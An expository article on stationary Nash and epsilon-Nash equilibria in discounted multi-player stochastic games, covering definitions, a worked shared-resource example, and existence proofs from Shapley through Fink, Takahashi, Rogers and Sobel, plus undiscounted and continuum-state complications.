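# Nash and epsilon-Nash equilibria in discounted stochastic games with many players

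## The game, the players' policies and the two kinds of equilibrium

A stochastic game, or Markov game, is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who interact over many rounds in a situation that their choices alter. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 for two players with opposed interests. Later authors extended it to the general-sum case, which allows any number of players with any mixture of interests. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) lists competition over natural resources, data packet routing and computer games among the model's uses. The usual solution of such a game is a Nash equilibrium, which is one way of behaving for each player such that nobody can gain by changing theirs alone. An epsilon-Nash equilibrium (ε-Nash equilibrium) loosens this condition, requiring only that nobody can gain more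 than a small amount ε.

### The game and its payoffs

A finite discounted stochastic game has n players and S states. In each round, all players see the current state s, and each player i picks one of Aᵢ actions without seeing what the others pick. The state and the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) determine each player's reward rᵢ(s, a), which is between 0 and 1, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next round takes place in state s′. Play never ends, and a reward t rounds ahead has γᵗ times the weight of the same reward now, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

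A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a policy profile π contains one policy for each player, with the players randomising independently. Player i's payoff from π, when play starts in state s, is

Vᵢ(s, π) = (1−γ) · E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ·rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²·rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The factor 1−γ makes the weights of all rounds add up to 1, so the payoff is a weighted average of the rewards and, like them, lies between 0 and 1. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information*, use this scale. Many other authors leave the factor out, which changes what a given ε means.

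Suppose n players share a resource, such as a fishing ground, that is either healthy or depleted. In each round while it is healthy, each player either restrains, for a reward of 0.5, or takes, for a reward of 1. If k players take, the resource stays healthy with probability 1−k/n. Otherwise it is permanently depleted, and all rewards are 0 from then on. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. If all the players always restrain, each has a payoff of 0.5. If they all take, each gets a reward of 1 in the first round, the resource collapses, and each player's payoff is (1−γ) × 1 = 0.1.

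### What a policy may depend on

In the widest class of policies, a player's choice may depend on the whole history of states and joint actions. With two states and ten players who have two actions each, there are 1,024 joint actions, and a rule for the third round alone must cover 2 × 1,024 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 histories, or about 8.4 million. The number of histories grows without limit as the game continues, so history-dependent policies form an infinite-dimensional space. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022) point out in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* that the standard existence theorem for one-round games does not apply to such a space.

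A time-dependent policy uses only the current state and the number of rounds played. MIT's lecture notes *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) call this class "Markovian", while other writers say "nonstationary Markov". A full description of such a policy is infinitely long, since it needs a separate rule for every round. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, therefore specify the policy only for the first H rounds and use an arbitrary rule, such as uniform random play, from then on. With H = ln(1/ε)/(1−γ), the later rounds carry a total weight of at most ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, H is about 46.

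A stationary policy does not depend on time either. It consists of one probability distribution over the player's actions for each state, which the player uses every time the game visits that state. Vrieze remarks in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies* that the player then has to remember only as many decision rules as there are states, and needs to observe only the current state.

With many players, a stationary profile takes far fewer numbers to write down than the game itself. A distribution over Aᵢ actions takes Aᵢ−1 numbers, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the whole profile takes the sum over players of S(Aᵢ−1) numbers. The table of rewards and transitions has a row for every state and joint action, or S·ΠAᵢ rows. For the shared resource with ten players, the profile takes 20 numbers and the table has 2,048 rows. With a hundred players, the profile takes 200 numbers and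 the table has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows. A rule about the number of takers can replace the table in this particular game, but an arbitrary game has no such short description. The profile grows in proportion to the number of players while the table grows exponentially, and much of the difficulty of games with many players comes from this mismatch.

Payoffs are easy to compute too, at least once the averaging is done. Let r̄ᵢ(s) be player i's average reward in state s when everyone follows the stationary profile, and let P̄ be the S-by-S matrix of average transition probabilities. The payoff from s is the present reward at weight 1−γ plus the payoff from the next state at weight γ. That gives S linear equations in S unknowns, and Vrieze writes down their solution:

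Vᵢ = (1−γ)(I − γP̄)⁻¹ r̄ᵢ,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when γ is below 1, because the series I + γP̄ + γ²P̄² + … converges to it.

### One player against fixed policies

Suppose every player except i follows a stationary policy. Averaging over their random choices gives a reward and transition probabilities that depend only on the state and i's own action. Player i then faces a Markov decision process, which is a stochastic game with a single player. Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* proves David Blackwell's classical result on the form of i's best reply.

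The proof starts from an operation Ψ on vectors x that assign a number to each state:

(Ψx)(s) = max over i's actions b of [ (1−γ)·r̃(s, b) + γ·Σ P̃(s′ | s, b)·x(s′) ],

where r̃ and P̃ are the averaged rewards and transitions and the sum runs over next states s′. If two vectors differ by at most d in every state, their images under Ψ differ by at most γd. Repeated application therefore squeezes all vectors together, and exactly one vector w satisfies Ψw = w. Now let i choose, in each state, an action that attains the maximum for w. This is a stationary policy with no randomness in it.

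No policy, even one that uses the full history of play, earns more than the policy built from w. After any history ending in a state s, a rival policy's expected value of (1−γ) times the present reward plus γ·w(next state) is at most w(s), because w(s) is the maximum of that quantity. If we multiply the inequality for round t by γᵗ and sum over all rounds, the w terms cancel except for w at the starting state, so the rival's payoff is at most that value. For the policy built from w, all the inequalities are equalities, so it earns exactly w.

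A player who cannot gain by switching to another stationary policy therefore cannot gain by switching to a time-dependent or history-dependent one, so it is enough to check stationary deviations. Each player also has a single policy that is best from every starting state. Checking whether a stationary profile is an equilibrium thus amounts to solving n one-player problems. With many players the averaging is the difficulty, because in an arbitrary game it runs over all joint actions of the other n−1 players. In the resource game it is trivial, since only the expected number of other takers matters.

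This argument requires the other players' policies to be stationary. If their policies depend on time, the state must include the round number, and the best reply is in general time-dependent too. If their policies depend on the whole history, the state must be the entire history.

### Nash and ε-Nash equilibrium

A stationary profile π is a Nash equilibrium from every state if, for each player i, each state s and each alternative policy πᵢ′,

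Vᵢ(s, π) ≥ Vᵢ(s, (πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)),

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone but i. It is an ε-Nash equilibrium from every state if the inequality holds once ε is subtracted from the right-hand side. An exact equilibrium is the case ε = 0, and at least one in stationary policies always exists, as Arlington Fink and Masayuki Takahashi separately proved in 1964.

Take the resource game and the profile in which everyone restrains. A deviating player has one alternative worth considering, which is to take in every round for as long as the resource lasts. The payoff v of this lone taker satisfies v = 0.1 + 0.9(1−1/n)v, so

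v = 0.1/(1 − 0.9(1−1/n)) = n/(n+9).

When all players restrain, each gets 0.5. A lone taker also gets exactly 0.5 with nine players, and less with fewer, so all-restrain is an exact equilibrium for n up to 9. With ten players the taker gets 10/19, or about 0.526, so all-restrain is only a 0.026-equilibrium. With a hundred the taker gets 0.917, a gain of 0.417, which is too large for the profile to be much of an approximate equilibrium. The taker gets the whole extra reward but adds only 1/n to the risk of collapse. This added risk shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the damage if everyone takes for the same reason is as great as ever.

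All-take, by contrast, is an exact equilibrium for every n of at least 2. A lone restrainer gets 0.05 now and keeps the resource alive with probability only 1/n, so its payoff is 0.05/(1−0.9/n). This is 0.091 with two players and 0.055 with ten, both below the 0.1 from taking. With two to nine players, the game therefore has at least two equilibria, one of which gives every player up to five times the payoff of the other.

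We can also test a profile one state at a time. The stage game at state s is the one-round game in which a joint action gives each player (1−γ) times the present reward plus γ times the payoff that π yields from the next state. Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, shows that if the players' choices at every state form a Nash equilibrium of the stage game there, the stationary profile is an equilibrium against all deviations. However, he also proves for two players with opposed interests that choices within δ of optimal at every state can be as much as δ/(1−γ) from optimal overall, and the same summation over rounds gives the bound for n players. In the resource game with ten players, someone who takes once and then returns to restraint gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.505, a one-step gain of 0.005. The bound then allows a total gain of up to 0.05. The actual gain from taking permanently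 is 0.026, about five times the one-step gain.

### From every state or from a start distribution

Many papers compare payoffs only after averaging over a fixed start distribution μ, which gives the probability of each possible starting state. This requirement is weaker than equilibrium from every state. Daskalakis and colleagues define both versions and reserve the word "perfect" for equilibria that hold from every state. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, also require equilibrium from every state. They call the solution a Markov perfect equilibrium, as economists do.

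A game with two players and two states shows the difference. Again let γ be 0.9. In state 1, only player 1 has a choice. Staying gives player 1 a reward of 0.5 and player 2 a reward of 1, and the game remains in state 1. Crossing gives both players 0 and moves the game to state 2 permanently. In state 2, only player 2 has a choice, between sharing and spoiling. In each round, sharing gives player 1 a reward of 1 and player 2 a reward of 0.5, while spoiling gives both players 0.

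The profile in which player 1 stays and player 2 would spoil is an exact equilibrium if play starts in state 1. Player 1 gets 0.5 and would get 0 by crossing, while player 2 already gets 1, the highest payoff in the game. But from state 2, player 2 gets 0 and could get 0.5 by sharing, so the profile is an ε-equilibrium from every state only if ε is at least 0.5. Player 1 stays because of a threat that player 2 would have no reason to carry out. The stronger definition rules out this outcome because its condition also applies in state 2, where player 2 must share. Player 1 then crosses for a payoff of 0.9, and player 2 gets 0.45 instead of 1. Deng and colleagues, following Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille, consider the absence of such empty threats one of the main advantages of Markov perfect equilibrium.

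If the start distribution μ gives every state positive weight, an ε-equilibrium from the start also limits what a player can gain at each state. One policy is a best reply from all states, so the possible gains at the separate states are never negative and can be realised jointly. If their average under μ is at most ε, the gain at state s is at most ε/μ(s). For a uniform start over S states, the convention Jin and colleagues adopt, an ε-equilibrium from the start is an Sε-equilibrium from every state, and an exact equilibrium from the start is exact from every state. In the two-state game, a uniform start leaves player 2 an average gain of 0.25, which corresponds to a gain of 0.5 in state 2.

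The distinction matters less for whether an equilibrium exists. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) proves that if a game in the class it treats has a stationary equilibrium for one start distribution, the game also has a stationary equilibrium for all initial states. The two equilibria may be different profiles, as the example of staying and spoiling shows.

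In the resource game with a hundred players, history-dependent policies can sustain full restraint as an exact equilibrium, but stationary policies cannot. Suppose everyone restrains until somebody takes, after which everyone takes for ever. A player who deviates gets 0.1 at once. The resource survives that round with probability 0.99, and the deviator can then do no better than take along with everyone else, for a total of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.189. Restraint yields 0.5, so nobody deviates. The threat is credible because all-take is itself an equilibrium. If everyone instead follows the stationary policy of always restraining, a player can gain 0.417 by deviating. These results are consistent with the reduction to a Markov decision process, which concerns the best reply to opponents whose policies are stationary.

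### An approximate equilibrium need not be near an exact one

An ε-Nash equilibrium need not be close to an exact equilibrium, either in the players' policies or in their payoffs. The definition bounds only what a player can gain by deviating alone. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) warns that finding an ε-equilibrium is not necessarily a step toward finding an exact one, since there may be no exact equilibrium nearby.

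In the resource game with ten players, all-restrain is a 0.026-equilibrium, and all-take is the only exact stationary equilibrium (ignoring behaviour after collapse, which affects nothing). Suppose that in some stationary equilibrium of the n-player game, player i restrains with positive probability while the resource is healthy, and let v be i's payoff from that state. Restraining must then be at least as good for i as taking. It lowers i's present payoff by 0.05 and raises the chance that the resource survives by 1/n, which is worth 0.9v/n, so v must be at least n/18. Because restraining is optimal for i, v also equals 0.05 + 0.9hv, where h is the probability that the resource survives when i restrains. Since h is at most 1, v is at most 0.5. Both conditions can hold only if n is at most 9, so with ten or more players, every player takes with certainty in every exact stationary equilibrium.

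So at n = 10 each player gets 0.5 in the approximate equilibrium and 0.1 in the exact one, and every player does opposite things in the two profiles. Approximate equilibria can also differ greatly from exact ones in one-round games. A textbook survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives a matrix game with a single exact equilibrium in which a quite different pair of actions, with very different rewards, is also an ε-Nash equilibrium at ε = 1. The construction in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2016) yields an ε-Nash equilibrium at total variation distance one, the largest possible, from an exact equilibrium in which no player randomises.

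For a fixed game, every ε-equilibrium in stationary policies is close to an exact equilibrium if ε is small enough. The set of stationary profiles is closed and bounded and payoffs vary continuously on it, so a sequence of ε-equilibria with ε shrinking to 0 can accumulate only at exact equilibria. How small ε must be depends on the game. With ten players, all-restrain remains an ε-equilibrium until ε falls below 1/38. If players lose something by changing policy, or estimate their payoffs with some error, they may well ignore a gain of 0.026 from deviating, and all-restrain would then be a more sensible prediction of behaviour than the exact equilibrium. They are much less likely to ignore a gain of 0.417.

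### What a given ε means

The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of payoffs. Omitting the factor 1−γ makes payoffs run from 0 to 1/(1−γ) and multiplies every gain by 1/(1−γ). When payoffs reach 10, the ten-player temptation of 0.026 becomes 0.26, and the hundred-player one becomes 4.17. Rewards between −1 and 1 double the range again. The table converts the definitions in four papers to a single scale.

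| Paper | Rewards | Factor 1−γ | Where the condition holds | Their ε, for rewards and payoffs in [0,1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Nie | 0 to 1 | yes | every state, or one named state | ε |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | −1 to 1 | yes | start distribution, or every state | ε/2 |
| Jin and colleagues | −1 to 1 | no | uniform start | (1−γ)ε/2 |
| Deng and colleagues | 0 to a maximum R | no | every state | (1−γ)ε/R |

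The conversion is harmless while γ stays fixed, but it matters when γ approaches 1. An ε of 1 on the scale without the factor equals 0.1 on the normalised scale at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99, so the same unnormalised ε becomes stricter as γ rises. Terminology varies too, and Jin and colleagues usually use "Nash equilibrium" to mean an ε-Nash equilibrium whose ε shrinks polynomially with the size of the game, keeping "approximate" for a constant ε.

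The definition of ε-Nash equilibrium uses the largest gain available to any one player, whereas NashConv, a common measure in computational work defined in *Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the gains of all players. In the ten-player resource game, all-restrain has a largest gain of 0.026 and a NashConv of 0.26. With a hundred players, the figures are 0.417 and 41.7. A bound on NashConv therefore bounds every player's gain, but a bound on the largest gain can understate NashConv by a factor of n.

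## Existence of stationary equilibria, 1953 to 1971

Every finite discounted stochastic game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. Shapley proved this for two-player zero-sum games in 1953, and his proof also gives a way to compute the solution. A proof for n players with arbitrary rewards followed in 1964, but it doesn't give a way to find the equilibrium.

### Shapley's contraction

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied the two-player zero-sum case. His games had no discount factor but, according to the *Stochastic game* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, had a non-zero probability of ending at every step, whatever the players chose. If that probability is always 1−γ, round t takes place with probability γᵗ, so the expected total reward equals the discounted sum with discount factor γ.

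A one-round zero-sum game is a matrix M whose entries are player 1's payoffs. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem it has a value, val[M]. Player 1 has a mixed action (a probability distribution over actions) that earns at least val[M] on average against anything player 2 does, and player 2 has one that keeps player 1's average at or below val[M]. Now suppose the players knew, for each state s′, the amount v(s′) that the rest of the game would be worth to player 1 from there. The present round would then be an ordinary matrix game, and Shapley's operator T puts the value of that matrix game in place of v(s):

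(Tv)(s) = val[ (1−γ)·r(s, ·) + γ·Σ P(s′ | s, ·)·v(s′) ].

If every entry of a matrix changes by at most d, its value changes by at most d, because each player's old mixed action still guarantees the old amount to within d. Changing v by at most d in every state changes each matrix entry, and therefore Tv, by at most γd. T is a contraction with factor γ, so exactly one vector w satisfies Tw = w. Applying T repeatedly from any starting point converges to w, and each application multiplies the error by at most γ. If the initial error is at most 1, 44 applications are enough to reduce it to 0.01 at γ = 0.9, and 459 are enough at γ = 0.99.

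The vector w is the value of the whole game. If player 1 uses, in each state, an optimal mixed action of the matrix game built from w, then in every round the expected value of (1−γ) times the current reward plus γ·w(next state) is at least w(current state), whatever player 2 does. Summing over rounds with weights γᵗ cancels the later w terms, as in Blackwell's one-player argument, and shows that player 1 gets at least w from the starting state. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that player 2 can hold player 1 to w, so both players have stationary optimal policies.

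For example, suppose player 2 hides behind one of two doors in each round and player 1 guesses which. A right guess earns 1 and the game goes on. A wrong guess earns 0 and makes all later rewards 0. If the future after a right guess is worth v and γ = 0.9, the matrix has 0.1 + 0.9v on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so its value is half of 0.1 + 0.9v. Starting from v = 0, T yields 0.05, 0.0725, 0.0826 and 0.0872, and the sequence approaches 1/11, or about 0.091. The k-th number is the value of the game that ends after k rounds, so Ozdaglar and colleagues present the iteration as backward induction from an imaginary last round. In the infinite game, both players choose each door with probability one half in every round.

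### What goes wrong with general rewards

One could try to replace val with the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game at each state. Nash (1950) showed in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that such an equilibrium always exists. But he also observed there that each player receives the same payoff in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, and that this need not hold in other games. It can fail even in three-player zero-sum games, because any two-player game becomes one when we add a player who has no choices and receives minus the sum of the other two rewards.

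For example, in the resource game with five players, suppose each player expects the healthy state to be worth v from the next round on. Whatever the others do, a player who takes instead of restraining gains 0.05 now and lowers their expected future payoff by 0.9v/5 = 0.18v. If v is above 5/18 (about 0.278), everyone restrains and the healthy state is worth 0.05 + 0.9v in the present round. If v is below 5/18, everyone takes and the state is worth 0.1. At exactly 5/18, all players are indifferent, every combination of actions is an equilibrium of the stage game, and a player's payoff can be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, depending on how many others take.

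This update is not a contraction, because the estimates 0.27 and 0.29 differ by 0.02 while their updates, 0.1 and 0.311, differ by about ten times as much. A contraction also has exactly one fixed point, and this update has three: 0.1 (all take), 0.5 (all restrain) and 5/18, where each player takes with probability 1/9. Each corresponds to a stationary equilibrium of the five-player game. One can still pick a stage equilibrium by some rule and iterate, but researchers studying learning found in the 1990s that such schemes may fail to converge.

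### The proof of Fink and Takahashi

Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, and Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, proved existence for n players in consecutive papers in the *Journal of Science of the Hiroshima University*. Takahashi acknowledged that his proof was closely related to Fink's. Both used the kind of fixed-point argument that Nash had used for one-round games, which rests on a 1941 theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, rather than a contraction argument on equilibrium payoffs.

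Kakutani's theorem concerns a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set K in finite-dimensional space, and a rule F that assigns to each point x of K a non-empty convex subset F(x) of K. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. If F has a closed graph, meaning that y lies in F(x) whenever points xₖ converge to x and points yₖ in F(xₖ) converge to y, then some point x lies in its own set F(x). The theorem does not determine where x is or whether it is unique.

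Takahashi takes K to be a set of pairs (v, π), where π is a stationary profile and v contains, for each player and each state, a guess at that player's payoff from that state. With rewards and payoffs in [0,1], the guesses fill a box with nS dimensions, and the profiles add the sum over players of S(Aᵢ−1) more. For the ten-player resource game, that makes 20 + 20 = 40 dimensions. K is closed, bounded and convex. At first nothing ties v to π, so most points of K pair a profile with quite wrong estimates of its payoffs.

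The rule F updates both halves of the pair at once. Given (v, π), compute for each player i, state s and action b

qᵢ(s, b) = (1−γ)·r̃ᵢ(s, b) + γ·Σ P̃ᵢ(s′ | s, b)·vᵢ(s′),

where r̃ᵢ and P̃ᵢ are again averages over the other players' actions under π. This is what i gets by choosing b now if the guesses vᵢ are right about the future. Let wᵢ(s) be the largest of these numbers over i's actions. Then F(v, π) consists of all pairs (w, ρ) in which the profile ρ gives positive probability, for each player and state, only to actions that attain the largest value.

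We check that F meets Kakutani's conditions. Each wᵢ(s) is a weighted average of numbers in [0,1], so w stays in the box. There is only one w for each (v, π), and the policies ρᵢ(s) that qualify are all the mixtures of i's best actions at s, so F(v, π) is non-empty and convex. F has a closed graph because the numbers qᵢ(s, b) change continuously with v and π. Their maximum therefore does too, and a limit of mixed actions that attain the maximum also attains it at the limiting (v, π). By Kakutani's theorem, there is a pair (v, π) that belongs to F(v, π).

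Such a pair has v = w, and π uses only best actions with respect to v. So vᵢ(s) equals (1−γ) times player i's expected present reward under π, plus γ times the expected vᵢ of the next state. The payoffs of a stationary profile satisfy these same linear equations, which have only one solution, so vᵢ(s) = Vᵢ(s, π). But vᵢ also satisfies the maximum equation of the Markov decision process that i faces when the others follow π, and the only solution of that equation is the most that i can get from each state with any policy. Thus π gives player i the maximum from every state. Since this holds for every i, π is a Nash equilibrium from every state.

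Conversely, suppose π is a stationary equilibrium from every state, and let v = V(π). Then each vᵢ is the optimal value of player i's decision process, so vᵢ satisfies the maximum equation and πᵢ attains the maximum in each state. Hence (v, π) belongs to F(v, π). The fixed points of F therefore correspond exactly to the stationary equilibria from every state.

Fink combines the same tools differently. For each profile π he first solves every player's maximum equation, which has a unique solution because the update is a contraction when the other players' policies are fixed. He then applies Kakutani's theorem to profiles alone, using the map that sends π to the profiles that attain the maxima. Shapley's contraction argument fails for the equilibrium payoffs of n players, but it still works for one player at a time. Fink's players minimise costs, and each has their own discount factor, so the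 theorem does not require a common γ. He also remarks that the result holds when players must choose from a closed convex set of mixed actions, and for a countably infinite set of states if costs are bounded. A continuum of states is much harder to handle. Takahashi allows infinitely many actions if they form a compact space and rewards and transitions are continuous, and his proof needs Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite dimensions.

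### Why the best reply must be best from every state

Kakutani's theorem requires each set of best replies to be convex, but the best replies for a given start distribution do not always form a convex set. Suppose a single player starts in a state where the only choice is to go to X or Y, and then stays there forever. In either state, the player chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 each round. One optimal policy goes to X and takes the 1 there, but would take the 0 in Y. Another goes to Y and takes the 1 there, but would take the 0 in X. Each earns 1 in every round after the first because it never reaches the other state. Averaging the two policies state by state gives a policy with an expected reward of only 1/2 in each of those rounds, so the average is not optimal.

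Averaging the two policies state by state gives a policy that goes to X or Y with equal probability and, in either state, chooses the reward of 1 only half the time, for an average reward of 0.5 per round. At γ = 0.9, and with no reward in the first round, the payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The set of optimal policies is therefore not convex, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply to it. (A coin toss before play between the two complete policies would lose nothing, but it is not a stationary policy.) Requiring a reply to be optimal from every state excludes both policies, because each chooses badly in the branch it never enters.

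Rogers (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games*, based his existence proof on the convexity of each player's set of best replies. He wrote out the proof for two players and discussed the extension to n. He showed that, against a fixed stationary opponent, the policies that are optimal from every state form a convex polyhedron whose corners are the optimal policies without randomness. Any two optimal policies have the same payoff V(s) from every state s, so a player who mixes them for one round and then returns to one of them still gets V(s). Since the mixture loses nothing when used once, it loses nothing when used forever, so it is optimal too. Kakutani's theorem then applies directly to the rule that sends a stationary profile to its best replies, with no need for a bounded set of guessed values.

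Sobel (1971), in *Noncooperative Stochastic Games*, arrived at nearly the same results and learned of Rogers's work shortly after finishing the paper. He replaced Kakutani's theorem with the older one of L. E. J. Brouwer, which concerns a continuous function from K to itself where Kakutani's concerns a rule that assigns sets, and he found that this made the arguments somewhat simpler. One function that serves the purpose adapts Nash's second proof for one-round games. For a profile π, let gᵢ(s, b) be the amount by which player i gains by choosing b once at s and then returning to πᵢ, or 0 if there is no gain. Replace the probability πᵢ(b | s) by

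( πᵢ(b | s) + gᵢ(s, b) ) / ( 1 + Σ gᵢ(s, c) ),

where the sum runs over all i's actions c at s. This raises the probability of actions with above-average gains at the expense of the others, and it varies continuously with π. At a fixed point every gain is 0. Player i's payoff at s is the average over the actions that πᵢ uses, so at least one of these actions does no better than the average and has g = 0. The function would shrink its probability if any other action had a positive gain, and at a fixed point no probability shrinks.

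### Equilibrium state by state

All these proofs lead to the same characterisation. A stationary profile π is a Nash equilibrium from every state if and only if, at each state s, the mixed actions π prescribes form a Nash equilibrium of the stage game at s, with V(π) as the continuation values. Sorin proves the "if" part and obtains existence by applying Kakutani's theorem to the best replies in these stage games. For the "only if" part, suppose some action b gives player i a positive gain in the stage game at s. Then the policy that chooses b in the first round and follows πᵢ afterwards beats πᵢ from s, so π is not an equilibrium from every state.

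The characterisation greatly reduces the number of comparisons. A player with five actions in each of 20 states has about 9.5 × 10¹³ deterministic stationary policies, too many to check π against one by one, whereas checking each action at each state takes 100 comparisons. The search for an equilibrium still does not split into 20 separate one-round games, because the stage game at each state depends, through V(π), on what all the players do at the other states. A profile that solves every stage game for one guess at V will generally produce a different V.

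The same comparisons give a bound for approximate equilibria. Suppose no player can gain more than δ at any state by changing one action, so that for every player i, state s and action b

(1−γ)·r̃ᵢ(s, b) + γ·Σ P̃ᵢ(s′ | s, b)·Vᵢ(s′, π) ≤ Vᵢ(s, π) + δ.

The inequality holds in every round, however player i deviates. Summing it over rounds with weights γᵗ again cancels every V term except Vᵢ at the starting state, and the errors add up to δ/(1−γ). Player i earns at most Vᵢ(s, π) + δ/(1−γ) by deviating, so π is a δ/(1−γ)-equilibrium from every state. Conversely, a one-step change is itself a deviation, so if π is an ε-equilibrium from every state, no one-step gain exceeds ε. Therefore, if δ is the largest one-step gain, the smallest ε for which π is an ε-equilibrium from every state lies between δ and δ/(1−γ).

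In the ten-player resource game with γ = 0.9, the bound of 0.05 was about twice the true gain of 0.026 because it leaves out the probability that the resource is no longer healthy. A permanent taker gains 0.005 in every round in which the resource is still healthy, and the resource survives each round with probability 0.9. The gain in round t therefore has weight 0.9ᵗ × 0.9ᵗ = 0.81ᵗ, and the total is 0.005/(1−0.81) = 0.026. With a hundred players, the one-step gain is 0.0455 and the resource survives a lone taker with probability 0.99 per round, so the total is 0.0455/(1−0.891) = 0.417, compared with a bound of 0.455. The bound is nearly exact here because the deviation hardly changes the state in which it is profitable, which is common in games with many players.

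### What discounting buys

The proofs use γ < 1 to show that each player's Bellman operator against fixed opponents is a contraction and that payoffs are continuous in the stationary profile. Without discounting, continuity can fail. Suppose the players of the resource game care only about their long-run average reward, and all restrain except one, who takes with probability q in each round. If q = 0, everyone's average is 0.5, but for any q > 0 the resource eventually collapses and everyone's average is 0.

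Rogers and Sobel also treated long-run averages, and both had to restrict the transitions. Rogers assumed that each stationary profile leads play, from any starting state, into a single set of states that it never leaves. The resource game violates this because both the healthy and the depleted state are permanent if every player shows restraint. Mertens and Neyman (1982) proved in *Stochastic games have a value* that two-player zero-sum games have a value even without such restrictions. Good play may have to depend on the history, however, as in the Big Match, which Dean Gillette published in 1957.

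With three players even approximate stationary equilibria can disappear. János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and Koos Vrieze gave the standard example in 1997. In each round three players, arranged in a circle, each continue or quit. Nobody receives anything until somebody quits, and from then on the payoffs are fixed. A lone quitter gets 1, the next player in the circle gets 3 and the remaining one gets 0. If two neighbours quit together, the earlier of the pair in the circle gets 1, the later gets 0 and the player who continued gets 1. If all three quit, all get 0. (Dividing by 3 would bring these payoffs into [0,1].)

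Let the players quit with fixed probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃ per round, and let payoffs be undiscounted.

- If nobody ever quits, everyone gets 0 and anyone could get 1 by quitting.
- If only player 1 ever quits, player 3 gets 0 and could get 1 by quitting.
- If players 1 and 2 quit with positive probability and player 3 never does, player 1 gets 1 by quitting at once and 0 by waiting, so player 1 must quit with certainty.
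- If player 1 quits with certainty, player 2 prefers to continue and player 3 prefers to quit. But then player 1 could get 3 by continuing.
- If all three probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, player 1 must be indifferent between quitting, worth 1−x₃, and waiting for the others, worth x₃(3−2x₂)/(x₂+x₃−x₂x₃). Solving for x₂ gives x₃(2+x₃)/(1+x₃²), which is larger than x₃. By symmetry x₃ is larger than x₁, and x₁ larger than x₂, which is impossible.

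The remaining cases follow from the symmetry of the circle, so the game has no stationary equilibrium, and for small enough ε it has no stationary ε-equilibrium either. It does have an equilibrium in time-dependent policies, in which the players take turns quitting with probability ½, player 1 in the first round, player 2 in the second, player 3 in the third, and so on. The payoffs are 1, 2 and 1, and no player can gain by quitting earlier or later.

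The discounted version has a stationary equilibrium, by the theorem of Fink and Takahashi. If payoffs count from the round in which somebody quits, there is a symmetric equilibrium in which each player quits with probability 0.074 per round at γ = 0.9 and 0.0096 at γ = 0.99. The players are willing to quit because delay reduces their payoffs. As γ approaches 1 this effect vanishes, and so do the probabilities. If the players use such small positive probabilities in the undiscounted game, each is about equally likely to be the one who quits, so each has an expected payoff of about 4/3. A player who never quits gets 3 or 0 with equal chances, or 1.5 on average. The gain of 1/6 from never quitting does not shrink with the probabilities, so the limit of discounted equilibria does not help find an undiscounted one.

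For long-run payoffs, the central question is whether equilibria exist at all, even with policies that use the whole history. A uniform equilibrium payoff is a payoff vector that the players can approximate, to any tolerance, with a single profile that is an approximate equilibrium in all sufficiently long finite versions of the game. Eilon Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player absorbing game, in which all states but one are permanent, has such a payoff. Nicolas Vieille proved the same for every finite two-player game in 2000. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) makes partial progress on absorbing games with more players, in the case where the players receive nothing before absorption and something positive after it. The question is still open for finite games in general, according to Neyman's *Robust Optimization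 in Stochastic Games* (July 2026).

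## Games with a continuum of states, 1976 to 2022

A fish stock, a firm's capital or a household's wealth can take any value in a range, so economists who model them need games with a continuum of states. Shapley's theorem for two players with opposed interests extends to these games. Some n-player games with a continuum of states have no stationary equilibrium, but this was not known until the 2010s. Whether n-player games with a continuum of states have at least approximate stationary equilibria depends on their transition probabilities.

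### Why the fixed-point argument fails

With a continuum of states, a stationary policy must be a measurable function of the state, or expected payoffs are undefined. Fink and Takahashi's argument needs a notion of convergence under which every sequence of policies has a convergent subsequence and a limit of best replies is still a best reply. Ordinary convergence has both properties when there are finitely many states, but with a continuum each of the usual notions has only one.

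Let states be numbers between 0 and 1, and let the k-th policy choose action A where the k-th binary digit of the state is 0 and action B where it is 1. These policies do not converge pointwise, and neither does any subsequence. Weak convergence requires only that averages over sets of states converge, and in this sense the policies converge to the one that chooses A and B with equal probability in every state.

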